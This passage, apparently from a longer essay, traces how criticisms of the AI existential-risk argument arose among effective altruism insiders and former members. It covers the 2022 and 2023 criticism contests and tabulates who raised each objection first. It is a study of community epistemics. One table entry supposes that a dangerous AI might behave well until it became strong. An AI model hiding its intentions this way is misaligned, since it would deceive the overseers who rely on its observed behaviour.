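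In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel said that "something went wrong, epistemically", though he wasn't sure what. A 2018 post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano arguing against a very fast takeoff had changed many minds, and Garfinkel saw no clear reason why somebody couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s. Hanson had raised related doubts in 2008. An objection can be available for ten years before most of a community takes it seriously, so an early statement of it doesn't show that the community had dealt with it.

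In 2019 Tom Adamczewski developed the complaint about changing reasons more fully. He argued that the early case relied on a sudden leap by one system, that many people had since dropped this assumption, and that nobody had published the newer case in comparable detail. Carlsmith's 2021 report partly supplied such an account. It is debatable whether Adamczewski was an insider, since he could have studied the movement's arguments closely without belonging to it.

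### The 2022 criticism contest

The team that runs the EA Forum held a contest in 2022 for criticism of effective altruism. It promised $100,000 in prizes in *Announcing a contest* and ended up awarding $120,000 to 31 of the 341 entries. The largest prizes went to a pair of entries on how to estimate a charity's cost-effectiveness, a review of an AI forecast, and a new approach to population ethics. Seven runners-up received $5,000 each, and twenty others received $1,000 each.

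Judging by the organisers' summaries of the 30 public winners, only one attacked the evidence for a premise of the AI risk argument. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for her review of Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing power AI will need. Lin gave reasons why the AI designs of 2022 might not scale up to AGI. She also questioned whether the computation that evolution used can set an upper limit on what developers will need. The limit holds only if developers can efficiently search a range of designs that includes one capable of becoming AGI, and nobody knows how to specify such a range.

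Her review was about when AGI might arrive, and no public winner argued mainly that it would be safe. We can't tell whether the judges passed over such entries or hardly anyone wrote them. A few other winners discussed AI or existential risk without disputing a premise. Haydn Belfield, for example, won $5,000 for warning that well-meaning AI researchers might wrongly convince themselves they were in a race. David Thorstad won $1,000 for the argument about pessimism and longtermism that JWS cites.

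In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, a judge who read 170 entries wrote that the contest produced dozens of new points, but that most people made the same points, some of which dated from about 2011. The judge suggested that this could mean the movement ignores its critics, that critics don't read one another, or that there are only a few obvious things to say. The judge, whom the movement trusted to award prizes for criticism, also worried about an apparent "information cascade" in AI risk circles, in which people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it. That worry is one of the main process objections, and an insider was voicing it by 2022.

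The contest conspicuously failed to reward a pseudonymous entry warning that relying on Sam Bankman-Fried's money gave the movement a conflict of interest, though one judge later listed it among the entries worth highlighting. FTX collapsed soon after the contest. Zvi Mowshowitz did win $1,000 for *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, which told readers to ask what the announcement implied the judges would not reward.

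A second contest, run by Open Philanthropy in 2023, asked directly for challenges to the funder's views about AI. Open Philanthropy gave one of its $50,000 first prizes to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect advanced AI soon, whether aligned or not. It also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk. In reply to a question under *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, a staff member said that the winning entries were more sceptical than the judges and had not collectively changed the judges' views much. The prizes are good evidence that the funder did not punish all dissent about AI, but much weaker evidence that it was easy to persuade.

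### From Grace to the anonymous critics

Katja Grace, an insider who leads the research group AI Impacts, published a list of counterarguments to the case for AI risk in October 2022. She argued that very capable AI might not pursue goals single-mindedly, and that slightly wrong values might not be disastrous. She also thought the usual argument might prove too much, since it seemed to apply to large companies, which are more capable than any one person and don't share all our values. She presented these points as gaps in the case for AI risk, not as proof that AI would be safe.

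In March 2023, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope published a long reply to an interview with Yudkowsky. He argued that evolution is a poor guide to AI training and that learning within a person's lifetime is a better one. Barnett and colleagues made the same objection in 2025. Pope counts as an insider because he was part of the discussion on LessWrong, though he rejected much of what Yudkowsky believed.

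Early in 2023, about ten people who called themselves committed effective altruists published an anonymous critique of more than 20,000 words. Most of them worked on existential risk, and they had written most of the critique before FTX collapsed. They thought the movement welcomed "shallow" criticism, such as corrections to a calculation, but resisted "deep" criticism of its leaders or basic methods. They also said that calling someone "value-aligned" meant in practice that the person accepted a package of views, including the "techno-utopian approach". They took that last phrase from Cremer and Kemp, so the borrowing between Cremer and insiders went both ways. Nobody outside the group can check who they were or how many have since left the movement.

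### The order of the objections

| Objection | Earliest insider statement found | Earliest found from a former member | What the later version added | Main reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI won't suddenly outrun the world | Hanson, 2008 | None | | Slower versions of the argument remain |
| Tiny chances of vast benefits prove too much | Karnofsky, 2012 | Chugg, reported in 2022 | Criticism of longtermist calculations | Many people put the risk at several per cent |
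| The group selects people who already agree | Karnofsky, 2012 | Cremer, 2023 | The leaked scoring draft; private testimony | Some members disagree about AI and stay |
| Spreading the warning encouraged people to build AGI | Landau-Taylor, in private, 2013 | Landau-Taylor, 2025 | A history of three companies | AI might have arrived as soon anyway |
| Too few people decide for everyone | Cremer and Kemp, 2021 | Cremer, 2023 | An account of trying to get reforms | Opposing extinction needs no unusual values |
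| Current methods may not scale to AGI | Lin, 2022 (membership unclear) | Bouchard, 2025 | Six missing abilities; odds below 1 in 1,000 | Dangerous AI may not need all six |
| Evolution is a poor guide to AI training | Pope, 2023 | None | | Being able to adjust a network is not knowing how |
| Nobody can test the theory | Barnett and colleagues, 2025 | None clear; Goertzel is closest | | A dangerous AI might behave well until it was strong |
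| There is no good argument for any date | None | Landau-Taylor, 2025 | | Not knowing the date is no reason to expect a late one |
| Fear of AI covers an older pain | None | Valentine, after leaving in 2018 | | For some people the belief came before the distress |

Former members made the objection first only in the last two rows. No one who is clearly a former member seems to have made three of the objections, including the one about evolution, which bears most directly on whether developers can control an AI's goals. A study of only former members would miss some of the best technical criticism.

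The 2013 entry for Landau-Taylor depends on his own account of private conversations. Karnofsky had already written in 2012 that the institute's work would increase the risk of extinction if it affected that risk at all. But he gave a different reason, which was that the institute was encouraging people to build agents instead of tools.

### Critics who objected first and left later

Cremer counts as both an insider and a former member, because she published her paper with Kemp before she left and her Vox essay afterwards. The legitimacy objection therefore came from insiders before it came from former members.

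Cremer's objection may have contributed to her departure. She says she lost friends and mentors over the paper, which would have given her fewer reasons to stay. People responded much more warmly to Karnofsky's critique. The institute's director conceded many of his points, and several LessWrong readers praised his tone.

Part of the difference may be that Karnofsky criticised one small organisation, while Cremer and Kemp criticised a whole field. Karnofsky also helped run an organisation whose recommendation could bring the institute donations, so the institute had good reason to listen. Cremer was at the start of her career, in a field that depended on a few donors. Two cases can't show how a movement usually treats its critics, but they suggest that insiders can object more easily when other people need something from them.

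JWS also belongs in this group, having argued on the forum against giving AI safety overwhelming priority before announcing a departure.

### What leaving made possible

Five of the critics' contributions could be new, either as objections or as evidence.

Cremer and Kemp's proposal to study extinction apart from the question of an ideal future is probably their most original contribution. They published it while describing themselves as part of the community, so making the proposal didn't require leaving. But Cremer was already leaving, which made it easier, because a person who no longer expects a career in the field has less to lose from hostile reviewers.

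**Rejecting forecasts altogether.** Insiders who distrusted the movement's numbers usually kept using numbers themselves. Karnofsky gave two probabilities of over 90 per cent in his critique, and the anonymous critics who wrote in 2023 said there was nothing wrong with quantitative thinking, although they considered many estimates of existential risk arbitrary. Landau-Taylor goes further and denies that anyone can predict a technological breakthrough, though he isn't consistent about it. Insiders already knew of this idea. The contest judge had dismissed David Deutsch's argument about AI as extremely bad, and the forum writer who used Deutsch's ideas against AI risk never announced a departure. People can make this objection without leaving, though it may make them more likely to leave, because giving up probabilities means abandoning one of the rationalists' central habits.

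Insiders had described the pressure not to dissent, but they often felt unable to sign their names. One group of anonymous authors wrote that for most people, the only safe strategy was to keep quiet about deep disagreements. Even in a contest that paid for criticism, at least three winners used pseudonyms. Cremer and Kemp signed their criticism in 2021, and Cremer gave a fuller account after she had left. Leaving made it easier to give a signed account, which is better evidence because it is easier to check and the people in it can respond.

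**Blaming the movement for the race.** Insiders had worried about this since at least 2013, and Belfield's prize shows that they could discuss a related danger openly by 2022. Landau-Taylor mainly added a history of how the movement helped to launch OpenAI and Anthropic, which nobody could have written in 2013 because neither company existed. His distance from the movement probably made it easier to name the donors.

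**Treating fear of AI as an addiction.** Valentine's objection is the best example of one that depended on leaving the community. He says he recognised the habit only after he had mostly left the rationalist scene, and people may be unable to see a habit while they still have it. Still, he published the idea on LessWrong, where members debated it.
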